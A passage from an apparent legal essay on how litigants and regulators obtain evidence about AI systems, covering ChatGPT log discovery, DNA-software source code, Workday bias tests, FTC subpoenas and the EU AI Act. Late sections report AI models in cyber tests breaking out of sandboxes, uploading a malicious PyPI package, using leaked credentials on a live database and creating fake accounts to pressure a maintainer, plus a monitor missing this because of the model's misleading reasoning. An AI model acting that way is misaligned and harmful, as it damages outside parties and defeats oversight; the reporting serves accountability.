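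The point about fair use matters most for other cases. The party that chooses the search terms has considerable control over the result. If OpenAI had produced 5,000 conversations that matched its terms, the publishers could not have checked whether the terms had missed another 5,000, or determined what share of ChatGPT's use the matches represented.

The sample that arrived on 15 December 2025 was of little use. OpenAI had run it through an AI redaction tool, with extra layers of its own, which made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was more than a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026. According to the News Plaintiffs, that version still hid many of their own names and web addresses, which they needed to search for. De-identification can destroy evidence even when everyone agrees that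 it is necessary. The parties could have avoided much of the trouble by first trying the tool on a few thousand logs and letting both sides inspect the result.

The publishers also complain that OpenAI changed the sample they chose. They say it replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 after what it called a processing error. They also say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched a publisher's page from the web while answering. If so, the sample understates how often ChatGPT drew on their sites. Replacing a missing log is harmless only if it went missing for reasons unrelated to its contents. A protocol should therefore require the producing party to report and explain every substitution.

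*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that after Stein's ruling the publishers also wanted deleted chats retrieved. In March 2026 they won access to 88 million more conversations, in one set of 78 million and another of 10 million. Bloomberg Law reports that Wang's order covered logs from before OpenAI introduced its filter. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as anonymous and recently discovered, and says that the judge left privacy safeguards and other details to a confidential conference.

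The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI had compiled and de-identified the 78 million records by June 2023, before the lawsuit began. In May 2026, OpenAI told them that this set had been on the inspection machine since April 2025, so both sides had spent months fighting over data already available. A shared inventory listing each dataset by name, size and hash could have prevented this.

The additional logs supplement the sample of 20 million. They should provide better evidence of how often ChatGPT repeated articles from its training data before the filter. But they contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages, so for that part of the case the publishers still rely mainly on the original sample, which they criticise.

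In August 2026, OpenAI responded to the sanctions motion by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history". It said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). Much of the evidence in the motion is blacked out in the public copy, so outsiders cannot check the most serious allegations. The case had not reached trial by 2 November 2026, when the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

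### How much access to order

None of these orders requires a developer to hand over the weights of a large model, and a claimant will often do as well without them. If the developer freezes the disputed version, records its hash and lets the claimant's expert send it prompts, the expert can learn how it behaves without receiving the weights. An expert who needs to study the model's inner workings could do so on the developer's own machines, under rules like those for source code.

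Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for deciding how much access a court should order. A judge first compares what each side has, including models, logs, expertise and computing power. The request fails if the requesting party could already prove its claim, or could not prove it even with everything the producing party has.

The judge then identifies a baseline, the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of the claim, and estimates two quantities both for the baseline and for the access requested. The benefit is what the requesting party would have to spend to obtain equivalent access by itself. The risk is what the producing party might lose, taking account of how likely the loss is. The request passes if

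requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk.

Finally, the producing party may propose an alternative, such as a sandbox or a different mix of material. The alternative must serve the same purpose in the case and must not lower the ratio. A company that cares about secrecy above all may accept an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion against it on the disputed point, instead of granting access.

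Cen and colleagues apply the test to the copyright dispute described earlier, in which the developer says its model was only predicting stock journalistic phrases. The baseline is query access to all the relevant models. Permission to search the training data might also pass the test, unless the developer can show a serious risk to its business. De-identified logs might pass because they could show how widely the model had spread the articles. A full copy of the training data or the weights would probably fail, because it would add risk with little extra benefit.

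They suggest that a developer that has retired its older models might instead offer a search of the training data by web address or word sequence. This probably does not meet their own condition. Comparing older models with newer ones tests whether the newer ones learned to reproduce an article. The search tests only whether the article was in the training data, so it would not establish reproduction for a publisher that has to prove it.

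The larger difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure benefit or risk. Cen and colleagues allow any unit, including money, as long as the judge uses it throughout. Suppose querying the models would save the publisher $5 million and expose the developer to an expected loss of $500,000, a ratio of 10. Searching the training data would save the publisher $20 million but might leak a trade secret worth $100 million. If the chance of a leak is 1%, the expected loss is $1 million and the ratio is 20, so the request passes. If the chance is 3%, the ratio falls below 7 and the request fails. No judge has the data to tell a 1% chance from a 3% one, and the developer, which knows most about its own security, has an incentive to argue for the higher figure.

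The baseline can also cause problems when its risk is close to zero. If the public can already query a model, letting the publisher do so adds almost no risk. Dividing by that small number gives a very large ratio, so almost any further request will fail, however much the case depends on it.

Replacement cost is also an odd measure of what evidence is worth. A training dataset may be expensive to rebuild but contain little that bears on the claim. Nobody could recreate last year's ChatGPT conversations at any price, so their benefit can't be calculated this way. Cen and colleagues chose this measure because a court cannot know in advance how much a piece of evidence will help prove the claim.

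A court can sometimes estimate how useful a body of evidence will be by examining a sample first. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case from 2003, the relevant emails were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court used a sample to estimate what the tapes were likely to contain before it ordered a larger restoration, and then made the claimant pay part of the cost. A judge could do the same with chat logs or training data by ordering a search of a small random portion and counting the matches. The count would help the judge estimate the benefit of a larger search, but the judge would still have to guess the risk of a leak.

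## When trade secrets, privilege or third parties block access

A company that fears a leak will often refuse access by arguing that the material is a trade secret. It may instead claim privilege, which protects communications made to obtain legal advice, or say that the data belongs to its customers. All three objections have a sound purpose, but they can also prevent a claimant from checking statements the company continues to make in public.

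### Two courts and one DNA program

TrueAllele interprets DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis. It reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA results are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. Its maker, Cybergenetics of Pittsburgh, tightly restricts access to the source code.

In 2012 prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with murdering a 17-year-old in Long Beach, California, in 1977. His lawyer said that DNA from a stored slide was the only evidence against him. One laboratory calculated that about one African American in 10,000 would match the main DNA profile. Cybergenetics then tested the slide and reported that a match to Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion times more probable than a coincidence. Chubbs wanted the code for Cybergenetics' program so that his lawyer could question its creator, Mark Perlin,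 about the difference between the two figures.

The trial judge ordered disclosure of the code under a protective order. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court in August 2014, but the prosecutors would not hand it over, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele results. In *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), which lawyers call *Chubbs*, the California Court of Appeal reversed the judge and held that a defendant must make a "particularized showing" that a trade secret is relevant and necessary to the defence. Chubbs's lawyer and his forensic expert had both declared that they needed the code, but neither had explained what an examiner would do with it or what it might reveal. A third declaration was submitted only on appeal, and the court declined to consider it.

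Cybergenetics had a respectable argument for keeping its code secret. Perlin said it had spent 20 years and millions of dollars on 170,000 lines of code that a competitor could easily copy. The company discloses its method, and it offered to run extra tests on data from the defence. A laboratory can test the program without reading the code by mixing DNA from known people and checking whether the program picks them out.

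Six years later, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a case about a fatal shooting in Jersey City, the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, gave the defence access to the code, bug reports, change logs and testing records. The wording of the law does not explain the different results, because the two states have almost the same statute, which lets an owner withhold a trade secret unless that would "conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice".

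Better preparation explains some of the difference. Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathaniel Adams, had already reviewed the code of two similar programs. His 24-page declaration set out which materials he needed, how he would examine them and what kinds of defects he might find.

The New Jersey judges also examined the validation studies more closely. Cybergenetics, crime laboratories or both had carried out 36 since 2009, and seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those seven, and the other acknowledged his professional guidance. His involvement doesn't make the results wrong, and developers ought to test their own products. But none of the studies examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division considered this a question for computer scientists as well as DNA specialists,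 and the *Frye* standard required acceptance by both groups.

Testing has a further limit, because a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, whereas a breathalyser reading can be checked against a blood test. A laboratory can confirm that TrueAllele gives high ratios to people who contributed to a sample and low ones to people who did not, but it cannot determine whether the right figure for Chubbs was a trillion or a quintillion. Cybergenetics (2022) lists results from nine methods on the Chubbs data, ranging from ten thousand to more than a quintillion. The results from two versions of one program, LikeLTD, differ by a factor of about 1,700.

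All nine methods pointed towards Chubbs, so examining the code might not have cleared him. But the size of the match statistic still matters. If one person in 10,000 matches, about 50 people in a population of half a million will match, and the prosecution needs other evidence to pick one out. No jury considered this, because Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months.

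### The rule inside New York's program

The best evidence that reading code is useful comes from FST, the DNA program that New York City's medical examiner's office developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. A federal judge ordered the office to hand over the code, and the news organisation ProPublica later obtained an order making it public. Examiners found the undisclosed step described earlier, in which the program left DNA locations out of its calculation when the population frequencies of the relevant DNA variants added up to more than 0.97.

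Such a location tells an analyst little, since almost anybody's DNA would fit, but dropping it can still change the result because the program multiplies the ratios from all the locations together. Suppose the other locations give a combined ratio of 1,000 and this one gives 0.5, which is mild evidence that the suspect did not contribute. The full ratio is 500, and leaving the location out doubles it. FST had been through several validation studies without anyone outside the office noticing that it dropped these locations. The office eventually stopped using FST.

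*Pickett* also relies on errors in STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, which reportedly affected 60 criminal cases in Australia. This example is weaker because the judges accepted that testing, not code reading, had first exposed the errors, and a newspaper report they cited suggested that the corrected ratios were the same as the originals. One of the briefs in the case, however, said that 24 of the 60 cases had needed new ratios. The company behind the program, STRmix (2021), said some of the briefs' claims about it were incorrect. FST supports the case for reading the code without these complications. Tests can expose an error only if it affects one of the samples tested, whereas someone reading the code may notice a rule that applies to untested samples.

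Most courts have still refused to order disclosure. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings with disputes over access to TrueAllele's source code, and courts refused it in 21. The legal standard made little visible difference. Judges refused in 12 of 13 *Frye* cases and in all three state *Daubert* cases, although the judge in the only federal *Daubert* case ordered disclosure. The three successful requests were all fairly recent and cited faults that outside reviewers had found in similar software.

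A Pennsylvania court accepted TrueAllele in 2012 based on two studies, without mentioning that Perlin had co-written both. Later courts relied on that decision and then on one another, so the 21 refusals are not 21 separate assessments of the program. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, called the result a "house of cards".

### Access that is not really access

Cybergenetics offered to let Pickett's expert inspect the code at a time and place of the company's choosing, with a company representative watching and a video camera running. The expert could take handwritten notes but could not compile or run the program, and would automatically owe $1 million for any breach. The prosecutors relaxed some of these terms in negotiation but kept the limit to handwritten notes, the supervision and the automatic penalty. They also wanted the defence to carry $3 million in liability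 insurance.

Perlin estimated that a person could read ten lines an hour. At that rate, reading the program's 170,000 lines would take 17,000 hours, or about eight and a half years of full-time work. He offered the estimate to show that reading the code was pointless, but the judges concluded from it that the inspection on offer was inadequate, because nobody could assess the program in a reasonable time by viewing the code and copying parts of it by hand.

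The judges sent the case back for a workable protective order. Under the defence's draft, the expert would use a standalone computer supplied by Cybergenetics with the necessary software, and could take screenshots of relevant lines of code. The draft barred anyone with an interest in a competing product and let the court decide the punishment for leaks. For comparison, the judges cited the model order that the federal court in Northern California uses for patent cases, which imposes no automatic financial penalty and allows the other side to print parts of the code. If that order gives direct competitors enough protection, it is hard to see why a murder defendant's expert needs tighter control.

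California's rules would have allowed something similar in *Chubbs*. A California judge can vet each expert in private and must reject one who competes with the owner, unless no other expert is available. The state's Court of Appeal did not reach these safeguards because it held that Chubbs had not shown he needed the code.

### Workday's privileged bias tests

Privilege is harder to work around because it keeps the other side from seeing a document, whereas a protective order only limits who sees it. Privilege has mattered a good deal in *Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring case described at the start. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. He argues that employers delegated part of their hiring to Workday's software, which makes the company their agent and liable under the same laws. Workday compares its skills-matching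 feature to a spreadsheet that carries out instructions.

Workday stated in its public AI Fact Sheet that it had tested the feature for bias, and the applicants asked for the results and the underlying data. Workday replied that its in-house lawyers had directed the testing, and that even the data was protected because the lawyers had chosen which fields to include. It also said it no longer had access to the dataset, which Cen and colleagues say raises the question of whether anyone preserved it.

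A good reason to protect tests like these is that a company should be able to ask its lawyers whether a product breaks the law, and it may avoid asking if the answer will become evidence against it. The applicants replied that privilege covers communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). How often a tool rejects older applicants looks like a fact, but a dataset that lawyers assembled to give advice may reveal what they were worried about.

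In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the magistrate judge, Beeler (2025), set a timetable in May 2025 for fuller arguments. She ruled for Workday on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice, not business, and that the company had not given the data to a regulator. Mentioning the tests in a fact sheet did not waive the privilege.

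Those reasons also limit the ruling. A company would find it harder to withhold the results of tests it ran to win customers or satisfy a regulator. A party that relies on privileged tests in court to prove its product is fair will normally have to disclose them, so Workday may have to choose between keeping the results secret and using them in its defence.

Other companies have a clear incentive to keep their bias tests privileged, and Maatman and colleagues, who write for corporate lawyers, advise them to do so by putting the testing under legal direction. If most vendors do this, they can keep telling customers that they test for bias without claimants ever seeing the results. The best answer is probably to leave the old tests privileged and let the claimants run new ones, since privilege protects Workday's study of the software but not the software itself. The claimants need records of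 real applicants to run those tests.

### Data that nobody will hand over

Workday stores those records on its servers but says they belong to the employers. A US litigant only has to produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control". CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the outcome largely to Workday's standard contract, which gives each customer ownership of its content. Workday also stores each customer's data separately.

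Workday's position is partly reasonable. Employers would hesitate to store personnel files with a company that handed them to anyone who sued it, and the applicants in those files have a privacy interest. But when the claimants subpoenaed employers, some replied that the claimants should ask Workday.

The claimants pointed out that the contract lets Workday release a customer's data if a court orders it to. In the same May 2026 order, Beeler held that this did not give Workday control of the data, because it had no right to obtain the data from its customers on demand. The reasoning is a little circular, since a court order would let Workday release the data, but the court won't issue one because Workday lacks control. She encouraged the parties to work out a solution together. One fairly easy option would be a consent form in which the employers who had sent the claimants to Workday authorised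 it to release their records.

Workday suggested that the claimants could buy applicant data from other companies or use training data that it had agreed to produce. Neither is a good substitute. Cen and colleagues think the training data is the material a model used to learn how to represent skills. It would not show who applied to a given employer, how the software scored them or whether they got any further. Purchased data would have the same gap unless it came from employers using these features.

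The claimants' allegations make employer-level records especially important. In its 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described a second tool, Workday Assessment Connector, which allegedly learns that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends fewer of them. If so, the tool might disadvantage older applicants at some companies but not others, and data pooled across employers could hide the difference.

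Beeler did order Workday to produce its own EEO-1 reports and the documents it held for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Workday uses its own hiring tools, so these records could show what it knew about demographic gaps. An EEO-1 report counts a company's employees by job category, race and sex. It doesn't cover age or rejected applicants, so it is a poor source for the age claim.

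### The fight over class status

The claimants won a different point in June 2026, when Judge Rita Lin let their claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that she found the link to California sufficient because the claimants allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools there. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) describes the later bid for class status on behalf of Black and other protected applicants.

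Workday opposed it in two filings on 10 November 2026, which Bot Mutiny summarises. Workday argues that the proposed classes would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that recruiters make the decisions. It also says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

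The court has not ruled on these arguments from Workday. The missing ages are a problem for the claimants, who have to prove their case. The people who joined the age claim know their own ages, but a disparate impact analysis also needs the results of younger applicants. The ages are missing partly because the May ruling denied the claimants access to the customers' records. Employers may also not have collected them, since many avoid asking applicants their age. In that case, the records will contain only clues, such as graduation dates.

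Workday also argues from the claimants' own declarations that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers that had a disputed feature switched on as from those that did not. This similarity is weak evidence about the features' effect, because people join a lawsuit about rejections after employers reject them. Their declarations would describe rejection at both groups of employers even if the features doubled the rejection rate. A useful comparison would include the applicants who got interviews.

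The claimants can still subpoena employers directly, and they don't need data from all of them. Results for every applicant at ten large employers that used a feature, with some indication of age, would probably be more useful to the court than another 10,000 declarations. CDF Labor Law notes that in its May order the court described even imperfect statistical evidence as having "at least some probative value". It also warns employers that if they fail to keep data on adverse impact, a claimant or an agency may be able to infer that adverse impact occurred.

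### Neutral experts

A court can reduce the risk of disclosure by appointing an expert who works for neither side, as Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows US federal judges to do. Cen and colleagues list neutral review among the substitutes an employer might offer for direct access to its screening system. In a case like Mobley's, the expert could receive applicant records from several employers and report only how many people the software marked down in each age group. This would keep each employer's files from the other employers and applicants' names from the claimants.

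Independent examination worked in *State v. Chun* (2008), where the New Jersey Supreme Court made a breathalyser manufacturer disclose the device's source code for review, and the reviewers found significant errors.

However, a single neutral expert can miss things, and a court may be reluctant to question the only report it has. *Pickett* favours an examiner working for "someone in defendant's shoes", partly because programmers with similar training tend to overlook the same mistakes. An expert looking for a reason to doubt the program will probably search harder than one who has to certify it. A neutral expert seems good enough for a count of rejections by age, where both sides can agree on the method beforehand, but the defence has a strong claim to its own expert when the dispute is over 170,000 lines of code.

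### Proving a result without revealing the model

A vendor can use cryptography to prove that a particular model produced a particular score while keeping the model secret. Suppose a simple hiring tool awards 5 points for each year of experience and 4 for each certificate. An applicant with three years and two certificates scores 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 23. The vendor could prove that the tool produced this score without disclosing the 5 or the 4.

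Before any dispute, the vendor publishes a commitment to each of these two weights. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the number inside, and the vendor can't swap it later. To make one, the vendor picks a secret random number r for the weight w and calculates

C = g^w × h^r

where g and h are fixed public numbers. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime number. The random r hides the weight. Changing the weight without changing C would require the vendor to know which power of g equals h, and with suitably chosen numbers of this size nobody can work that out in practice.

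When the applicant challenges her score, the examiner takes the two published commitments and her record of three years and two certificates, and calculates

C₁³ × C₂² = g^(3w₁ + 2w₂) × h^(3r₁ + 2r₂).

The exponent of g on the right is her score, so the examiner has built a commitment to the correct score without knowing either weight. The vendor then states the score, 23, and the combined random number R = 3r₁ + 2r₂. The examiner calculates g^23 × h^R and compares it with that commitment. If the two match, the committed weights give 23. If the vendor had claimed 25, it could not have found an R that produced a match.

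For a tool this simple, the calculation takes a fraction of a second, but the method is weaker at keeping the weights secret. Each proven score gives the examiner one equation about the weights, so the scores of two suitably different applicants reveal both weights. For a tool with 40 weights, 40 suitably different applicants would be enough. The leak comes from the scores themselves, so any method that reveals exact scores has the same problem.

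Large models need more elaborate proofs because the vendor has to prove every step of a calculation that involves more than addition and multiplication. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, while the run itself would normally take a few seconds at most. That is practical for one disputed answer but not for every answer a popular chatbot gives, so a vendor would probably commit to the model in advance and produce proofs only on request.

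A valid proof shows that the committed model gives this output for this input. Like a matching hash, it does not show that the vendor used that model on the day in question, so the examiner still needs dated records. It also cannot show that the record of her experience was accurate or that the weights are fair. New York's medical examiner could have proved every FST result this way, and each proof would have been valid even though the code contained the undisclosed rule.

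## How regulators obtain evidence

A regulator can demand much of the material that Workday's claimants failed to get, even before anyone files a lawsuit. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or simply to assure itself that a company is obeying the law. A court reviewing the agency's demand checks little more than whether the agency has authority to conduct the inquiry and whether the demand is reasonably definite and seeks reasonably relevant material. By contrast, Derek Mobley had to plead a plausible case of discrimination before he could count on getting any documents from Workday.

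### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, has two main tools. A civil investigative demand compels a company to produce documents, answer written questions or give sworn testimony. An order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act compels a company to write a report, even if the FTC does not suspect it of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the commission voted 3-0 to send such orders to seven companies with companion chatbots. It asked, among other things, how they reduce harm to children, enforce their age restrictions and use what people tell the chatbots.

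A report that a regulator requires from a company can supply facts that no existing document contains, such as the number of under-age accounts the company closed in a year. Private claimants can also send written questions, but in US federal court they can normally ask each opponent only 25.

If a company refuses a civil investigative demand, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Privilege still applies, so the FTC might have as much trouble getting Workday's bias tests as the job applicants did. Trade secrecy is a weaker objection than it is in a lawsuit, because the law already forbids the FTC to publish the secrets it collects. The FTC has no general power to enter a company's premises and inspect its servers, but the General Data Protection Regulation gives European data protection authorities the power to access both premises and data-processing equipment.

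The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, in an inquiry that began in the summer of 2026. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* quotes a spokesperson confirming the subpoenas, which went out on 14 October. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

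In a security inquiry, the FTC needs the marketing materials to show deception. They establish what customers were told about a product, which the agency can compare with incident records of what the product did. In an earlier demand to OpenAI, summarised by the law firm FKKS, the agency similarly requested every public statement about the accuracy of OpenAI's products, every disclosure about their risks, and any research into what consumers understood. The FTC has also brought cases against vendors over false accuracy claims.

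On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Testimony helps establish facts that documents record poorly, such as who knew about an incident before a product launch and why nobody delayed the launch. Anthropic has told investors that the probe could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

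State attorneys general have similar powers. In June 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) described one joint investigation. On 14 October, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. Once states sue, they depend on discovery like any other party, so they benefit from collecting as much evidence as they can beforehand.

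The FTC generally keeps its investigations confidential, so an applicant or patient with her own claim may learn nothing from the agency unless it sues, settles or publishes a report. She can ask the company for copies of what it gave investigators, as the *Lokken* claimants did, but a court may limit the request to material about the tool in her case.

Companies may also have to report information without being asked. In October a federal task force co-chaired by the FTC's chairman announced that all AI companies must give immediate notice of security incidents and fix them. This requirement will produce evidence only of the incidents that companies notice, and Anthropic took seven months to notice one of its own.

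### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

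In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked its login details, and the model used these to enter the company's live database.

Anthropic's first account, from 30 July, covered three incidents. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents for the search and missed a set of runs that also had a connection. Anthropic found these runs in August, including a fourth incident from January, because it had to assemble complete records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had not yet begun its work.

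Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. Its evidence was that Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. By September Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had acted recklessly.

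One experiment was particularly damaging to the earlier explanation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses the model had received from outside systems during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding events. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the responses that way at only about 1% of its steps. The model could evidently recognise the signs, so a lack of information does not explain what it did. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

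The difference matters to a consumer protection agency because versions of the model were on sale. In the July account, the main fault was in a test environment that no customer uses, but in the September account, part of the fault was in the model itself. An investigator who accepted the July account and closed the file in August would have had the wrong explanation.

Parts of the September assessment are more believable because they are damaging to Anthropic. The company says its pre-release checks gave no warning of a problem this severe. It also says it trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits and one without. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it even though it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The company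 now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

A US court can admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, but this passage may be more useful to the FTC as a guide to what to request. The test scores for both versions, the employees' comments and the record of the decision to release the second version should all exist. Without the assessment, an investigator might not have known there were two versions.

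The reassuring findings need more checking. Anthropic says it found no attempt at concealment and no other incident of similar severity, and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. These are mostly claims that something did not happen, so their strength depends on how well Anthropic searched.

### What an outsider would need to check it

Regulators first need a complete list of test runs, drawn from a source other than the transcripts, such as billing records for the computers that ran them. Anthropic's July search missed the fourth incident because its list of runs was incomplete.

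The outsider would then want to know how often the search misses an incident on the list. When Anthropic tried one of its routine monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The figure rose to about half when Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning. That reasoning had led the monitor, itself a Claude model, to treat the surroundings as simulated. The search of 9.2 million transcripts may share this weakness if the reviewing model read the same kind of reasoning. The search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, which is somewhat reassuring. The outsider could test it harder by planting invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

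Reading a random sample would not settle the matter. The first scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no incident. When a sample of n contains no cases, a standard rule puts the upper limit of the true rate, with 95% confidence, at about

3 ÷ n.

The upper limit on the incident rate here is 0.1%, which would still allow about 472,000 incidents. To be equally confident that there were fewer than ten, the reviewers would have to read well over 100 million transcripts. Sampling works for common faults, such as a hiring tool that rejects too many older applicants, but is nearly useless for events this rare.

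Records held by third parties would be better evidence. A model that breaks into another company's system leaves traces in the test environment's network logs and on the victim's computers. Anthropic says Irregular built the test environments, so an investigator could ask Irregular for a list of every outside address the tests contacted. A regulator can demand the list even if neither company wants to provide it, and Curi reports that the FTC plans to send demands to third parties.

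Public records have already confirmed part of what happened. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) describes how someone called Boyd, apparently working in early August, identified the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded, mlflow-ui. This is good evidence that the upload happened, since Boyd did not get the information from Anthropic, but it doesn't show why the model did it. To investigate that, outsiders can use the full Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic published. They would also need the six other transcripts from the seven runs behind the four incidents, and frozen copies of the models to repeat the experiments.

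### Access by agreement

The terms of outside access can vary widely, as METR's work shows. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days during testing. Two METR staff members and a contractor investigated the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the copy of the report that beSpacific reposted, and concentrated on a single week of events.

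Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had much less access when they reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they state that they worked only from the company's own report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and they say they changed none of their conclusions. Even so, a reviewer who sees only the company's report can find weak arguments in it but has little chance of finding an incident that the report omits.

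For the four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period in question and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement was for eight weeks, with an option to extend. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would also get employee-level access to internal systems.

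Anthropic agreed to give METR access that may well go beyond what the FTC could obtain in the same time. An agency, however, can require a company to answer, and a false answer can be a crime. The most useful arrangement would have the agency require the access and people like METR's researchers do the work.

### Staff, computing power and time

Agencies often have the legal power to collect far more evidence than they can examine. One investigator spending a minute on each of Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts would need about 77 years of full-time work. Some transcripts would take much longer than a minute to review, such as the Mythos 5 transcript, which contains more than 1,800 actions.

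An agency would therefore have to use AI to read the records, and some of the best models for the job come from the companies under investigation. It could use a competitor's model, or one it can download and run itself, and check the results against a few hundred transcripts that people have read. Repeating Anthropic's experiments would be harder, because the agency would need either the weights and enough computers to run them, or supervised time on Anthropic's machines.

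The longer a regulator waits to demand records, the more of them may already have been deleted. The FTC sent its demands nine months after the earliest of the four incidents. In such demands, it normally tells recipients to stop routine deletion, but this cannot restore records they have already deleted.

A government body can avoid some of these difficulties by running its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models, largely through agreements with developers, and keeps its own records of how the models behave. Its evidence is still open to dispute, and gathering it carries risks. When AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking skills, it deliberately allowed internet access, and the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the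 model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

AISI and Anthropic each analysed the model's behaviour and published their findings on the same day in October. AISI had set up the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each had a reason to blame the other's work. Two analyses of the same events are still better than one, particularly when the analysts have opposing interests.

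### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives regulators powers designed for AI systems, whereas the FTC relies on powers Congress wrote for businesses in general. The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National market surveillance authorities oversee most high-risk systems, a category that includes many hiring and credit-scoring tools.

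| Power | What the authority can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | A general-purpose model's documentation and other information needed to assess compliance | The Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose and what it needs |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk |
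| Access to data (Article 74) | A high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing datasets | The access is limited to what the authority needs for its task |
| Source code (Article 74) | A high-risk system's source code | The code is necessary to assess conformity, and other checks have failed or proved insufficient |

The Commission would normally begin with an information request. Before sending one, it may hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information or for refusing access for an evaluation.

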